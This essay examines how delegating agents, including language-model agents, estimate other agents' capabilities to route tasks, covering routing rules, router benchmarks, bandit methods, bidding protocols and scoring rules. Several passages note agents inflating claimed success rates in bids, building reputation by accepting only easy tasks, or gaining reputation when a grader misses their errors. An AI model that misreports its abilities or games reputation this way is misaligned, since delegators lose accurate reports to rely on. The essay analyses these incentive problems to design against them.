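# Modelling other agents' capabilities to route tasks, and what stays private

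## What routing requires and what an agent can keep private

An agent delegates when it hands a task to another agent. The agents may be people, firms or, increasingly, programs built on large language models that plan, use tools and call on one another. To delegate well, an agent needs some idea of what the others can do. This raises the questions of how accurate that idea can become and how much of the other agents' own knowledge it also reveals.

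An AI agent that must check a long supply contract for errors before its client signs could read the contract itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists three other options: a sub-agent whose capabilities the agent knows fully, an outside agent it has come to trust, and an agent it has never worked with. These options differ in expected cost and degree of confidence. The unfamiliar agent may be cheap and excellent at contracts, but the first agent cannot be sure, and the unfamiliar agent's owner may not want it to disclose which data it uses or what instructions it follows.

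The delegator is the agent that has a task and decides who should do it, and the delegate is the agent that receives it. Routing means choosing which agent does each task, and the delegator can choose itself. A capability model of an agent is anything that lets a delegator predict how likely that agent is to succeed, and at what cost. It can be as simple as a profile, which is a table or short text with, for example, success rates by skill.

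### The routing rule

To route a task, an agent multiplies each candidate's probability of success by the value of the task, subtracts the cost of using that candidate, and gives the task to the candidate with the highest result.

Suppose the contract check is worth 10 to the delegator, in the same units in which it counts costs. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time and costs 4, which yields 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. Agent B succeeds 70% of the time and costs 1, which yields 6. The delegator succeeds half the time at no cost, which yields 5. So B gets the contract, although A is the better reader of contracts. With other stakes the same three agents rank differently:

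| Value of the task | Agent A (90%, cost 4) | Agent B (70%, cost 1) | Delegator (50%, no cost) | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 2 | Delegator |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 5 | B |
| 20 | 14 | 13 | 10 | A |

B is the best choice between 5 and 15, and the best choice switches at each of those values. *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) proves that this pattern is general for routers that pick one language model per query. As the weight on cost changes, the best choice stays the same over an interval and then switches to another model.

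*Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent rule for a router that minimises errors within a fixed average budget. It proves that the best router sends each prompt to the model with the lowest sum of error probability and λ × cost, where the budget determines λ. If λ is one divided by the task's value, this rule picks the same agent as the one above. For the contract worth 10, the sums are 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for the delegator. The paper considers language models that answer prompts and does not discuss delegation between agents, but the same rule applies if a delegator is added as a candidate.

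The cost term has to include delegation overhead as well as the delegate's fee. Tomašev and colleagues count negotiation, drawing up the agreement, checking the result and the delegator's own reasoning as overhead, and they conclude that short, certain, low-stakes tasks may not be worth delegating. In the example, an overhead of 1.5 on every hand-off would lower A to 3.5 and B to 4.5, and the delegator would keep the contract.

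### Which errors change the choice

Some of a delegator's estimates will be wrong. Suppose only B's success rate is uncertain, and the true rate is 70%. The delegator will still choose B if it estimates the rate at above 60%, because 0.6 × 10 − 1 equals the 5 available elsewhere. An estimate of 95% is therefore harmless despite being off by 25 points, while an estimate of 58%, off by only 12, leads the delegator to pass B over and get an expected value of 5 instead of 6.

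Errors about A matter even less. A costs 4, so it would yield 6 if it never failed, which only ties with B. A mistake about A's success rate therefore cannot change who gets this contract unless it makes A look infallible.

The loss of 1 in the 58% case is the delegator's regret, meaning the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice it made. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017) grades a prediction by the regret of the decision it leads to, and Tsiourvas and colleagues train their router on regret directly. They object to the usual procedure of predicting quality and cost separately and then choosing, because the errors in the two predictions can compound.

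*When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) gives the exact condition under which a wrong estimate changes the decision whether to use a skill on a given task. The skill is worth using if its gain clears a threshold, so the decision changes only if the threshold lies between the estimated gain and the true gain. The loss is then the distance from the true gain to the threshold, which cannot exceed the error in the estimate. The paper does not deal with delegation, but choosing between B and a fallback worth 5 has the same form. If B's true value is 6 and the delegator estimates it at 4.8, the delegator chooses the fallback and loses 1, which is less than the error of 1.2.

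When several estimates are wrong at once, the loss can be larger, up to the amount by which the delegator underestimates the best agent plus the amount by which it overestimates the one it chooses. Suppose the delegator puts B at 65% and itself at 58%. It then expects 5.5 from B and 5.8 from its own work, so it keeps the contract and loses 1. The two errors are 0.5 and 0.8, which puts the limit on the loss at 1.3.

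A capability model with lower average error therefore does not necessarily route better. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) points out that average error in predicted probabilities does not determine regret for a model that carries out an action whenever its predicted probability of a hazard is at or below a fixed threshold. The paper separates false allows, where the model acts but should have declined, from false rejects, where it declines but should have acted. A delegator that wrongly hires B (a false allow) sees B's results and can correct itself, but one that wrongly passes B over (a false reject) sees no results from B and may keep making the same mistake.

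In one version of its test, the paper also subtracts a penalty for hazards from the chance of success. The simple routing rule leaves out harm, which can vary widely between failures. An agent may produce a bad draft that is easy to discard, or it may delete a database that can't be recovered. If every failure on the contract did damage worth 10, B would fall to 3, A to 4 and the delegator to 0, so A would get the work. Where failures do harm, the delegator needs to predict how an agent fails as well as how often.

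### Four things to know about another agent

A delegator might know whether another agent will succeed, what it will do, what it believes about the world, and how it works inside. The routing rule depends only on whether the agent will succeed and at what cost.

An agent's actions depend on its policy, the rule that maps its situation and goal to its next action. Its beliefs include its world model, which predicts the results of an action in a given situation. If the agent is a program, its internal workings consist of code, weights and intermediate computations.

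In chess, anyone can expect a grandmaster to beat a club player without being able to predict any of the moves. Under the Elo system, the standard way of rating chess players, a player rated D points above their opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. The ratings are based on wins, draws and losses, and the calculation doesn't use the moves.

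Predicting the moves is much harder. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a network called Maia-3 on human blitz games from the chess site Lichess and tested it on 884,049 positions. Given the board, the seven positions before it and both players' ratings, the network predicted the human's move 57.1% of the time. The previous best was 55.9%. A position offers more than 20 legal moves on average, so this is far above chance, but the network is still wrong on more than four moves in ten. The gap between the 57.1% and the 0.76 means little because they measure different things, but the forecasts differ in how much information they need. The forecast behind the 0.76 needs one number per player, while predicting moves also takes the whole board and its recent history. Adding earlier positions to the input raised accuracy substantially, which fits the researchers' suggestion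 that players follow plans that the current board does not reveal.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work, uses a thought experiment to argue that an expectation about the result need not rest on hidden expectations about the moves. An observer assigns probabilities to each possible move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. A second player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from exactly those probabilities. The observer's forecasts of each move are therefore the same for both players, yet the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. An unexpected move by Deep Blue also suggests that it has found something good, while an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

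The two cases differ in the observer's belief that Deep Blue selects moves because they lead to wins, which the move probabilities do not contain. The gap exists only because the observer, like every real delegator, has too little computing power to work through every continuation.

Knowing how an agent works inside also doesn't let a delegator predict everything it will do. Deep Blue's programmers understood how it chose its moves but could not foresee them. As Arbital points out, anyone who could foresee every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A delegator who could predict a delegate that well would need the delegate only to save time or money.

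Correctly predicting what an agent will do doesn't necessarily reveal what it believes. A spectator who predicts that a grandmaster will sacrifice a rook may not know whether the grandmaster has calculated a forced win or is gambling that the opponent will falter under pressure. A good predictor of behaviour can also work quite differently inside from whatever it predicts. Monroe and colleagues found features inside Maia-3 that respond to forks, pins and other chess patterns. They call these results preliminary, and features in the network are not direct evidence about the minds of the people whose moves it imitates.

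So a delegator can predict success without the other three kinds of knowledge, but it must assume something about the delegate's goals. A delegate's past results are a guide to its future ones only while it keeps the same goals and the tasks are similar. The grandmaster's rating, for example, is no guide to the result of a game the grandmaster has been bribed to lose.

### Private information and privileged access

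Private information is anything an agent could share but has not, such as its data, instructions, tools or beliefs. Suppose B holds a database of old contract disputes and has nearly used up its computing budget for the day. Both facts affect whether it will succeed with the contract, and B could state them in a sentence, but its past results may reveal neither. Tomašev and colleagues want delegators to have facts like these, including a delegate's current load, its remaining budget and the space left in its context window (the amount of text a language model can take in at once).

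Privileged access is a way of knowing about oneself that is unavailable to an outside observer, even one with all the behavioural evidence. For example, a patient knows she has a headache without observing her own behaviour, while a doctor could watch her for a week and remain unsure. Similarly, an agent would have privileged access if it could detect from its internal state that its reading of a clause was a guess, even though nothing it had ever written would let an observer tell that guess from its confident readings. Researchers have begun to test whether language models have any such access.

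Private information and privileged access are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent knows something that the delegator does not. They differ in what disclosure gives the delegator. Once B hands over its database, the delegator can consult it just as B does. If B reports that it is guessing, the delegator still has to take B's word for it, with no independent way to check. Good self-knowledge does not prove privileged access either. An agent that keeps a log of its failures may predict the next one very well, but so could anyone else who read the log.

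For routing, the problem with private information is whether the agent is willing to share it, whether it will do so honestly, and what it would lose by sharing. If the agent has privileged access to facts about itself, there is a limit to what a delegator can learn by watching it, however long it watches.

An agent can also reveal private information without stating it. If B accepts contracts from every firm in an industry except one, an observer may guess that B already works for that firm. Private information is exposed once an observer can reconstruct it from what the agent had to reveal to cooperate. Tomašev and colleagues note, however, that the best performance often requires sharing the full context, and that techniques for hiding data, such as computing on it in encrypted form, add a lot of computation.

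### A human precedent

Human groups have long worked with partial models of one another. In 1985 the psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term transactive memory for a system he first described in couples and families. Each member remembers some things and, for the rest, remembers who knows them. For example, one partner might keep track of the tax papers and the other of relatives' birthdays, and neither has to learn what the other knows.

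Later experiments tested the idea in work groups. Diane Liang and colleagues found that people who had trained together recalled more of a procedure and made fewer errors than people who had received the same training separately. In 2000, Moreland and Myaskovsky found that shared experience was not essential. Performance also improved when group members had no contact before the work began but received a ranking of one another's skills, which is a profile in the terms used here. Members of such groups usually have little reason to hide what they know, but software agents that work for rival owners may have strong reasons to do so.

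### Five views

Writers disagree about how much a delegator needs to know and how much a delegate can withhold. Some hold that a delegator can route well just by counting a delegate's past successes and failures, without asking it anything. Others hold that agents must report their own abilities, since a record is a poor guide to new tasks or to an agent's current state. A third view is that agents can cooperate without revealing their internals, by publishing an agent card (a machine-readable description of their skills and how to reach them) and exchanging only tasks and results. An opposing argument is that a complete capability model exposes what an agent knows, because an observer who could predict its performance on every task could infer its beliefs about the world. The last view is that behaviour never fully determines beliefs, so two agents could act alike in every observed case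 and still believe different things.

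## The view that a record of results is enough

The main argument for relying on a record is that a delegator can estimate both inputs to the routing rule, the chance of success and the cost, from work the candidate has already done. The same method works for a person, a firm or a closed commercial program, and the delegate shares nothing except its work. A record is also harder to fake than a claim, because an agent has to check contracts well to build a history of good contract checks.

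### From results to a capability model

The simplest model of this sort is a profile with one success rate per skill. After each task, the delegator records whether the work was good and divides successes by attempts. If B has checked ten contracts and got seven right, its entry for that skill is 70%. But ten results are little evidence, and the entry would also be 70% after 700 successes in 1,000 attempts.

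A Bayesian update shows how much uncertainty remains when there are few results. The delegator starts with a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible success rates whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Beta(1,1) is flat, which means that every rate is equally likely before any results. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β, so seven successes and three failures turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(8,4). The mean of that curve is α / (α + β) = 8/12, or about 67%. This is slightly below the observed 70% because the flat starting curve counts as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The curve is still wide, with 95% of its area between 39% and 89%.

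An estimate of 67% is above the 60% that B needs to get the contract in the earlier example. But about 30% of the curve lies below 60%, so there is about a 30% chance that hiring B is a mistake.

A table by skill also treats a two-page lease and a 300-page supply contract alike. To tell them apart, a delegator can train a predictor on the text of past tasks and on which agents succeeded at them. A program called an encoder first turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The predictor estimates each agent's chance of success on a new task. The simplest predictor, nearest-neighbour lookup, finds the past tasks most similar to the new one and counts how often each agent succeeded on them. More complex predictors replace the count with a trained neural network.

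Both methods start from nothing with each new agent. A delegator that has met many agents can do better by sorting them into types, which Stefano Albrecht and Peter Stone call type-based reasoning in their 2018 survey of agents that model other agents. Suppose a delegator has met three types of contract reader: careful ones that succeed 90% of the time, hasty ones that succeed on 90% of short contracts but only 40% of long ones, and weak ones that succeed on half of the contracts of either length. A newcomer, equally likely to be any of the three, gets a short contract right and a long one wrong. The probability of that pair of results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a careful reader, 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for a hasty one and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a weak one. Dividing each by their sum, 0.88, gives a 61% chance that the newcomer is hasty, 28% that it is weak and 10% that it is careful. The delegator can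 expect it to succeed on 79% of short contracts and 48% of long ones.

The delegator can infer this much from two results only because it starts with a list of types. If the newcomer is a fourth type that the delegator has never met, more results will only make the delegator more confident in whichever listed type is the closest fit, even though none is correct.

### How well learned routers do

Routers that pick one language model per query are the best-tested example of this approach, although their developers mostly designed them for single questions rather than delegation between agents. Early routers chose between a cheap model and an expensive one. FrugalGPT (2023) tried small models first and moved up to larger ones, and RouteLLM (2024) trained its router on data about which answers people preferred. Later routers choose from a dozen models or more.

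Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared ten routers under the same conditions, using 33 models and 21 datasets. One part of the test used 20 small models on 15 datasets covering mathematics, code, logic and other fields. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores from this part:

| How the model is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
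| By the lowest-scoring router (RouterDC) | 61.3% |
| The best single model for everything | 68.0% |
| By the highest-scoring router (Avengers) | 71.9% |
| The best model for each dataset, picked in hindsight | 73.1% |
| A correct model for each question if there is one, picked in hindsight | 91.6% |

The best router beats the best single model by about four points. It does slightly worse than a table listing the best model for each of the 15 datasets would. Avengers works much like such a table. It groups similar questions and learns which models do well on each group, without training a neural network. So these routers seem to use the text mostly to identify the subject of the question. On the 410 test questions that at most three of the 20 models could answer, Avengers chose a correct model only 24.6% of the time.

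With larger models, the savings were more useful. Li and colleagues had routers choose from 13 models from eight providers, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The best routers either beat GPT-5's accuracy by up to 4% or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several routers didn't beat GPT-5. The commercial router OpenRouter did 24.7% worse, but the comparison isn't quite fair because it chose from a different pool of models.

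In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with 21 routers on five benchmarks. Nearest-neighbour lookup scored 76.95% on average and the best router 77.01%. The best setups scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below perfect hindsight, depending on the benchmark. Different routers often sent the same question to different models, but their wins and losses roughly balanced, so their totals were similar.

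Part of any gap between a router and perfect hindsight is luck that no router could exploit. If two agents each have an independent 50% chance on a task, at least one of them succeeds 75% of the time, but a delegator that must choose beforehand can't do better than 50%. Lu and colleagues checked how much luck mattered on one benchmark by drawing ten answers from each model and counting a model as correct if most of them were right. The hindsight score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so luck explains little of the gap there, and some models are better at particular questions in ways the routers fail to predict.

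More data didn't help much either. The researchers raised the number of training questions from about 23,000 to 302,000, used a larger encoder and trained the whole router end to end. Together these changes added an average of 1.24 points across eight routers, leaving them 13.27 points below hindsight. With the larger dataset and encoder, nearest-neighbour lookup did as well as the trained routers. Lu and colleagues think further progress may require information beyond the question, such as the beginning of a model's attempt at it. This is a problem for the view that a longer record will eventually settle every choice, though the record does well for broad choices, such as which model to use for mathematics.

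Routers for teams of agents use the same ingredients. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MasRouter*, trained one that reads a task and decides how many agents to use, how they should work together, and which role and language model to give each one. After each attempt, training rewards correct answers and penalises cost. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the router cut the cost from $0.363 to $0.185. Yue and colleagues also report an average lead of 3.51% over RouterDC, which they treat as the best earlier method, but RouterDC later lost to the best single model in the table above.

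### Learning by hiring

Router benchmarks run every model on every question, but a delegator with real contracts gets one result per contract, from the agent it hired, so its choices determine what it can learn. Suppose B has left the market and a newcomer, C, offers to check contracts for the same fee of 1. C has no record, and the flat curve puts its success rate at 50%, so hiring C is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. The delegator can get 5 by doing the work itself. If it considers one contract at a time, it will never hire C or find out whether C is excellent.

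Hiring C once lowers the delegator's expected value by 1. If C succeeds, its estimated success rate rises to 2/3 and its value to 5.67, so the delegator gains 0.67 on every later contract by using C. If C fails, its estimated success rate drops to 1/3 and the delegator goes back to working alone. The two outcomes are initially equally likely, so the trial adds an average of 0.33 per later contract and is worthwhile only if more than three contracts remain.

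Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler can find out which machine pays best only by playing. In a contextual bandit problem, the gambler sees some information before each play and uses it to choose a machine. For a delegator, that information can be the kind of task, and the delegator keeps a separate estimate of how well each agent does each kind.

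Bandit methods differ in how they treat uncertainty. An optimistic rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each agent's estimate, so that agents with few results get tried. Thompson sampling draws a random success rate from each agent's curve and hires the agent with the highest draw. A pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. B's ten results give a mean of 67% with a standard deviation of 13 points, while another agent has succeeded 620 times in 1,000. If the penalty is half a standard deviation, B scores 60% and the other agent scores 61%, so B loses the job. If the same amount is added as a bonus, B wins by 73% to 63%.

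Qiao (2026), in *CADMAS-CTX*, applied a pessimistic rule to delegation between language-model agents. The system keeps a Beta distribution for each combination of agent, skill and kind of task, and scores the agent at the mean minus half a standard deviation. The starting distribution comes from the agent's own stated confidence, but with so little weight that results soon override it. The agent in charge of a task delegates part of it only if another agent's score exceeds its own by more than 0.05. A judge then marks the work as a success or a failure, and the system updates the distribution.

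Qiao separates kinds of task because an average over all of them can mislead a delegator however long the record grows. Suppose an agent has the best average success rate, but on a fifth of tasks its rate is 30 percentage points lower than a rival's. A delegator that looks only at the average will keep giving it those tasks, and will lose 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 successes per task across all tasks. Real models do differ in this way. On a set of 200 programming problems, GPT-4o solved 91.2% of the easy ones and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89.5%, but Claude solved 56.5% of the hard ones and GPT-4o 38.0%.

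One of the two benchmarks in the main tests was SWE-bench Lite, in which agents have to fix 300 real problems reported by software users. Qiao used two agents, one built for quick local edits and the other for work across a whole codebase, and sorted the problems automatically into isolated and chained ones. With one success rate per skill, the agents fixed 22.3% of the problems. Separate rates for the two kinds of problem raised this to 26.5%, and adding the penalty for uncertainty raised it to 31.4%. Almost all of the gain came from chained problems, where the rate rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. With only one rate per skill, the quick editor's good record on isolated problems had led to it being assigned chained problems it couldn't fix.

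On GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches, tools and several steps of reasoning, Qiao reports 44.2% for the full system and 38.1% for one rate per skill. These totals don't fit the paper's other figures. The paper lists 54 questions at the easiest level, 25 at the middle level and 86 at the hardest. The full system scored 48.5% on the easiest and 18.0% on the hardest, so even a perfect score on the middle level would bring its total to only 40.4%. If the last two counts are swapped, the reported total becomes possible, but then the result at the hardest level, where the full system's lead was largest, is based on 25 questions instead of 86. The system also used GAIA's own difficulty labels to sort the questions, which a delegator wouldn't have for real work.

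The SWE-bench result is therefore the better evidence. It held up despite some sorting errors. The automatic sorting was about 85% accurate, and the team still fixed 29.5% of issues when Qiao lowered the accuracy to 70%. At 50%, which is no better than chance, separate records did slightly worse than a single rate.

Qiao argues that the system's total loss from wrong choices grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, which would mean that mistakes become ever rarer. But the standard proof of that result is for optimistic rules. A pessimistic rule can settle on a mediocre agent with a long record and never hire a better one with a short record, just as the delegator above would never have hired C. The pessimistic rule made no mistakes when Qiao simulated agents facing a kind of task they had never seen, but the untested specialists in that simulation succeeded 35% of the time and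 the generalist 40%, so the cautious choice was bound to be right. If the specialists had succeeded 60% of the time, the same caution would have led the rule to choose the worse agent.

### The cost of evidence

Suppose one agent succeeds 80% of the time and another 70%, and a delegator wants to establish which is better. The usual formula for the number of trials each agent needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

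The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so two equally good agents would appear to differ in only 5% of such tests. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With rates of 0.8 and 0.7, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 trials of each agent. Distinguishing 80% from 75% takes nearly 1,100 trials of each.

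If each contract is worth 10 and the fees are equal, the better agent is worth 1 more per contract. A delegator that runs the full test on real contracts gives 290 of them to the worse agent, so it loses 290 compared with one that already knew which agent was better. A bandit method reduces this loss by shifting work towards the leading agent as results come in.

But few delegators need that much certainty. A delegator that tries each agent 30 times and hires the one with the better record will pick the better agent about four times out of five. If the two agents are so close that it takes thousands of trials to separate them, the delegator loses little on each contract by choosing the worse one.

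A delegator needs many more trials if it wants separate estimates for many kinds of task. With 12 kinds, 290 trials become 3,480 for each agent. On GAIA, Qiao found that going from 3 kinds to 12 lowered the reported score from 44.2% to 39.5% because each estimate rested on too few results. A predictor trained on task text needs fewer trials, since a result on one contract also improves its estimates for similar ones.

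Real records are also harder to compare than benchmark results because the agents may not have been given the same tasks. If a delegator sends its hardest contracts to A and the easy ones to B, A's success rate may be lower even though A is the better reader. Comparing them fairly requires a record of how hard each contract was, or some contracts that the delegator assigned at random.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a success. Benchmarks come with answer keys, but an error in a supply contract may go unnoticed for years. In *Augmented Runtime Collaboration for Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a language model grades each agent after a task and adjusts that agent's reputation. The system then multiplies the reputation by a score for how well the agent's description fits the next task. In a system like this, an agent whose mistakes the grader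 misses will gain reputation and get more work.

### Agents without a record

The most obvious objection to relying on records is that a new agent has none. A delegator can give it a short test instead. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR. Their system, BoundaryRouter, decides whether a question needs a full agent or only a single answer from a language model. The agent could search and use tools, but it was much slower.

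The researchers first ran both systems on 87 questions, 30 from GAIA and 57 from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. They stored each question with the two answers and the time each system took, but not whether the answers were correct. When a new question arrives, BoundaryRouter looks up the most similar stored ones and passes them to a language model, which compares the earlier answers and times using a fixed set of criteria and picks a system. The router therefore has a record of how each system behaved, but has to judge how good that behaviour was.

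The fairest results come from the set of new questions, because the other two test sets were the stored questions and a rewording of them. On the new questions, the language model alone got 64% right in an average of 4.5 seconds, the agent got 87% right in 232 seconds, and BoundaryRouter got 77% right in 92 seconds. Sending a random 38% of questions to the agent would take the same average time as BoundaryRouter and get about 73% right, so the router's choices added about four points.

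Wang and colleagues also compared BoundaryRouter with a router that had only a short description of the two systems. They scored each router from 0 to 1 on how well it picked the right system for each question. With GPT-5 as the router, the description alone scored 0.26 on the new questions and BoundaryRouter scored 0.61. Wang and colleagues say their method scored highest on these questions with all three language models they tried as routers, but their figures don't support this. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the description alone scored 0.58 and BoundaryRouter 0.54, and with Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 0.56. On the stored questions and their rewordings, BoundaryRouter scored higher with all three models, so past cases helped most dependably when the new question was close to one of them.

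The agent averaged 265 seconds per question on the original set, so even this small test of 87 questions adds up to more than six hours. It got 77% right, but with so few questions its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 86%. An agent that charges for its work may also refuse to take a free test.

New agents are also a problem for learned routers, many of which need retraining whenever the pool of models changes. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) describes two ways to avoid this. UniRoute, by Jitkrittum and colleagues, represents each model as a list of numbers based on a set of test prompts, so a new model can be added without retraining the router. ZeroRouter estimates the difficulty of a query separately from the abilities of particular models.

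A delegator can also use evidence from related work. When an agent has no results on one kind of task, Qiao's system adds up to two imaginary results from a similar kind. If C has succeeded on 80% of short leases and the delegator adds two results at that rate to the flat curve for long contracts, C starts with 2.6 successes out of 4, or 65%, which is enough to get it hired in the example above. If C turns out to be bad at long contracts, real results soon outweigh the two imaginary ones.

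### Changing tasks and silent updates

A record can also go out of date. The tasks may change while the agent stays the same, as when a client who used to send leases starts sending licensing deals. With GPT-5 as the router, BoundaryRouter scored 0.81 on reworded versions of its stored questions but only 0.61 on new ones. A delegator can at least notice this kind of change by comparing the new tasks with the old ones.

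A delegator that relies only on a record of results has no warning when the agent changes. A company that sells access to an agent can replace the model behind it and keep the same name, and the old results will still count towards the new model's estimated success rate. Suppose agent B has succeeded on 90 of 100 contracts when an update cuts its true success rate to 20%. If the delegator weights every result equally, its estimate of B's success rate will stay above 60% for about 75 more contracts, and about 60 of them will fail.

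The usual remedy is to give older results less weight. If the delegator multiplies all earlier counts by 0.95 before adding each new result, its estimate for B falls below 60% after about 11 contracts. But the estimate never settles. For a steady agent with a true rate of 70%, it keeps varying by about 7 points either way, which is enough to hide the difference between many pairs of agents.

Qiao tested sudden change in a simulation where a specialist's success rate fell from 90% to 20% halfway through 500 tasks. Qiao's system, which updated after every task, sent 4.2% of tasks to the wrong agent, compared with 18.5% for a central router. But the central router updated its records only once every 20 tasks, so much of its disadvantage may have come from that delay. When the specialist's ability rose and fell repeatedly, the error rate of Qiao's system doubled to 8.3%, because it never discounts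 old results. Qiao suggests adding such discounting as a future improvement. The router benchmarks don't test for changing abilities, since they use fixed sets of answers collected in advance.

Small declines are the hardest to detect. If an update lowers an agent's success rate from 80%, which the delegator knows from long experience, to 70%, the delegator needs about 137 further results to detect the drop with the same 5% significance and 80% power as before. A provider that updates its agent every few weeks may have replaced it again by then.

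## The view that agents must report their own abilities

A delegator that relies on results may need more than a hundred of them to notice that an agent has got worse, while the agent's owner could announce the change the day it happens. This is the main reason for asking agents about themselves. An agent has current information about how much work it has taken on, which of its tools are working, what data it holds and what its instructions forbid, all of which can change between tasks.

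Suppose B's 70% success rate is an average: on five days in seven, B has plenty of computing budget and succeeds 90% of the time, and on the other two it has nearly run out and succeeds 20% of the time. A delegator that knows only the average hires B for every contract worth 10 and gets an average of 6. If B states its remaining budget each morning, the delegator can hire B on good days, for an expected 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and do the work itself for 5 on bad days. This raises its average to 7.14. A longer record would not produce this gain unless the delegator could also tell which kind of day it was.

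Tomašev and colleagues would have a delegate disclose its budget, its workload, how long it expects to take, and which agents it is passing parts of the work to. They also point out that an agent can improve its reputation by accepting only easy tasks.

### Hayek on local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about whole economies in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on, he argued, concerns particular circumstances of time and place. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half-empty. A central planner never sees facts like these, because planners work from statistics that lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that the people who have such knowledge should make the decisions, and that they can learn what they need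 to know about everyone else from prices. If a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, the price rises and manufacturers use less tin, even if they don't know about the closure.

Hayek wrote about people and firms, but an agent's success rate is also a statistic and loses the same sort of detail. His argument supports bids more than it supports full disclosure. If B is short of computing budget, it can raise its price from 1 to 4 without giving a reason. A delegator that still expects B to succeed 70% of the time now values delegating to B at 3 and does the work itself.

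A delegator can learn little about quality from a price. Tin of a given grade is the same whoever sells it, but one agent may check a contract much better than another. The delegator therefore needs bidders to state their chance of success as well as their price, and honest estimates of success are harder to get than honest prices.

### The Contract Net protocol

In 1980 the computer scientist Reid Smith published the Contract Net protocol, a set of messages by which computers in a network could share out work through bids. It has four stages:

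1. **Announcement.** The delegator broadcasts a short description of the task. It also states who is eligible, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes.
2. **Bids.** Agents that are free and eligible compare the announcements they have received. Each bids on the task that suits it best and describes the abilities that matter for that task.
3. **Award.** The delegator compares the bids and sends the full task to the agent it picks.
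4. **Report.** The delegate sends back the result, and on long tasks it may also send progress reports.

One of Smith's examples was a network of sensors that tracked vehicles. A computer that needed signals from a certain area would announce the task to the sensors there, and each would reply with its position and sensor types. For the supply contract, the announcement might require agents that can read 300 pages of English commercial law by Friday, and a bid might list B's price, its database of old disputes and its finishing time.

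In this protocol, each agent chooses which announcements to bid on, using information that it never has to send, and the delegator then chooses among the bids. An overloaded agent, for example, does not bid. The delegator does not need a list of who can do what before it begins, so a newcomer such as C can bid on its first day.

Broadcasting every task creates a lot of traffic as the network grows, so Smith allowed a delegator that already knew of suitable agents to address them directly. He also assumed that all the computers served a common purpose and had no reason to exaggerate their abilities, so the protocol has no defence against a false bid.

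### Markets for delegated work

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose something similar for agents with different owners. Delegators would advertise tasks on decentralised market hubs, and agents or people would bid for them. A bidder could back its claims with digital certificates, which are signed statements from a third party that the agent has a certain skill. Agents built on language models could also discuss the task in ordinary language before either side commits. For example, B might ask whether the delegator cares about spelling mistakes or only about errors that could cost money.

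The two sides would then put their agreement into a smart contract, a program that carries out the terms automatically. The contract would specify how to check the work, the penalty for a breach, and the compensation for the delegate if the delegator cancelled. An agent that abandoned a task might have to pay the extra cost of hiring a replacement. If B had bid 1 and its replacement charged 3, B would owe 2.

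The alternative is a central registry that lists every agent's skills, past work and current availability. Tomašev and colleagues consider this unlikely to scale but give no direct argument. They do argue that a central coordinator is a single point of failure and becomes a bottleneck when it has too many agents to manage. But those objections apply to an agent that assigns all the work, and a registry that only answers queries has much less to do. Hayek's argument is more relevant, because an agent's load may change every few seconds and its registry entry would often be out of date.

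Certificates can't solve that problem either. A certificate issued in March may be good evidence that B can read contracts, but it doesn't show how busy B is in October. The delegator must rely on the bid alone for facts of that kind. Tomašev and colleagues propose the hubs but do not test whether bidders would be honest.

### Paying for honest estimates

The capabilities an agent advertises in a bid or on an agent card can be false. If an agent collects the same fee whether or not it finds the errors in a contract, and the delegator prefers agents that claim high success rates, the agent gains by claiming 99%.

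One remedy is to base part of B's pay on the accuracy of its estimate, but a rule that seems fair can still reward exaggeration. Let p be B's true chance of success and q the chance it reports. Suppose B earns q if it succeeds and 1 − q if it fails. With p = 0.6, an honest report earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while a report of 1 earns 0.6.

The quadratic score corrects this. It is closely related to a measure that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. The delegator pays 1 − (1 − q)² if the agent succeeds and 1 − q² if it fails. The agent's expected pay is then

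S(q) = p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²].

Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives

S(q) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

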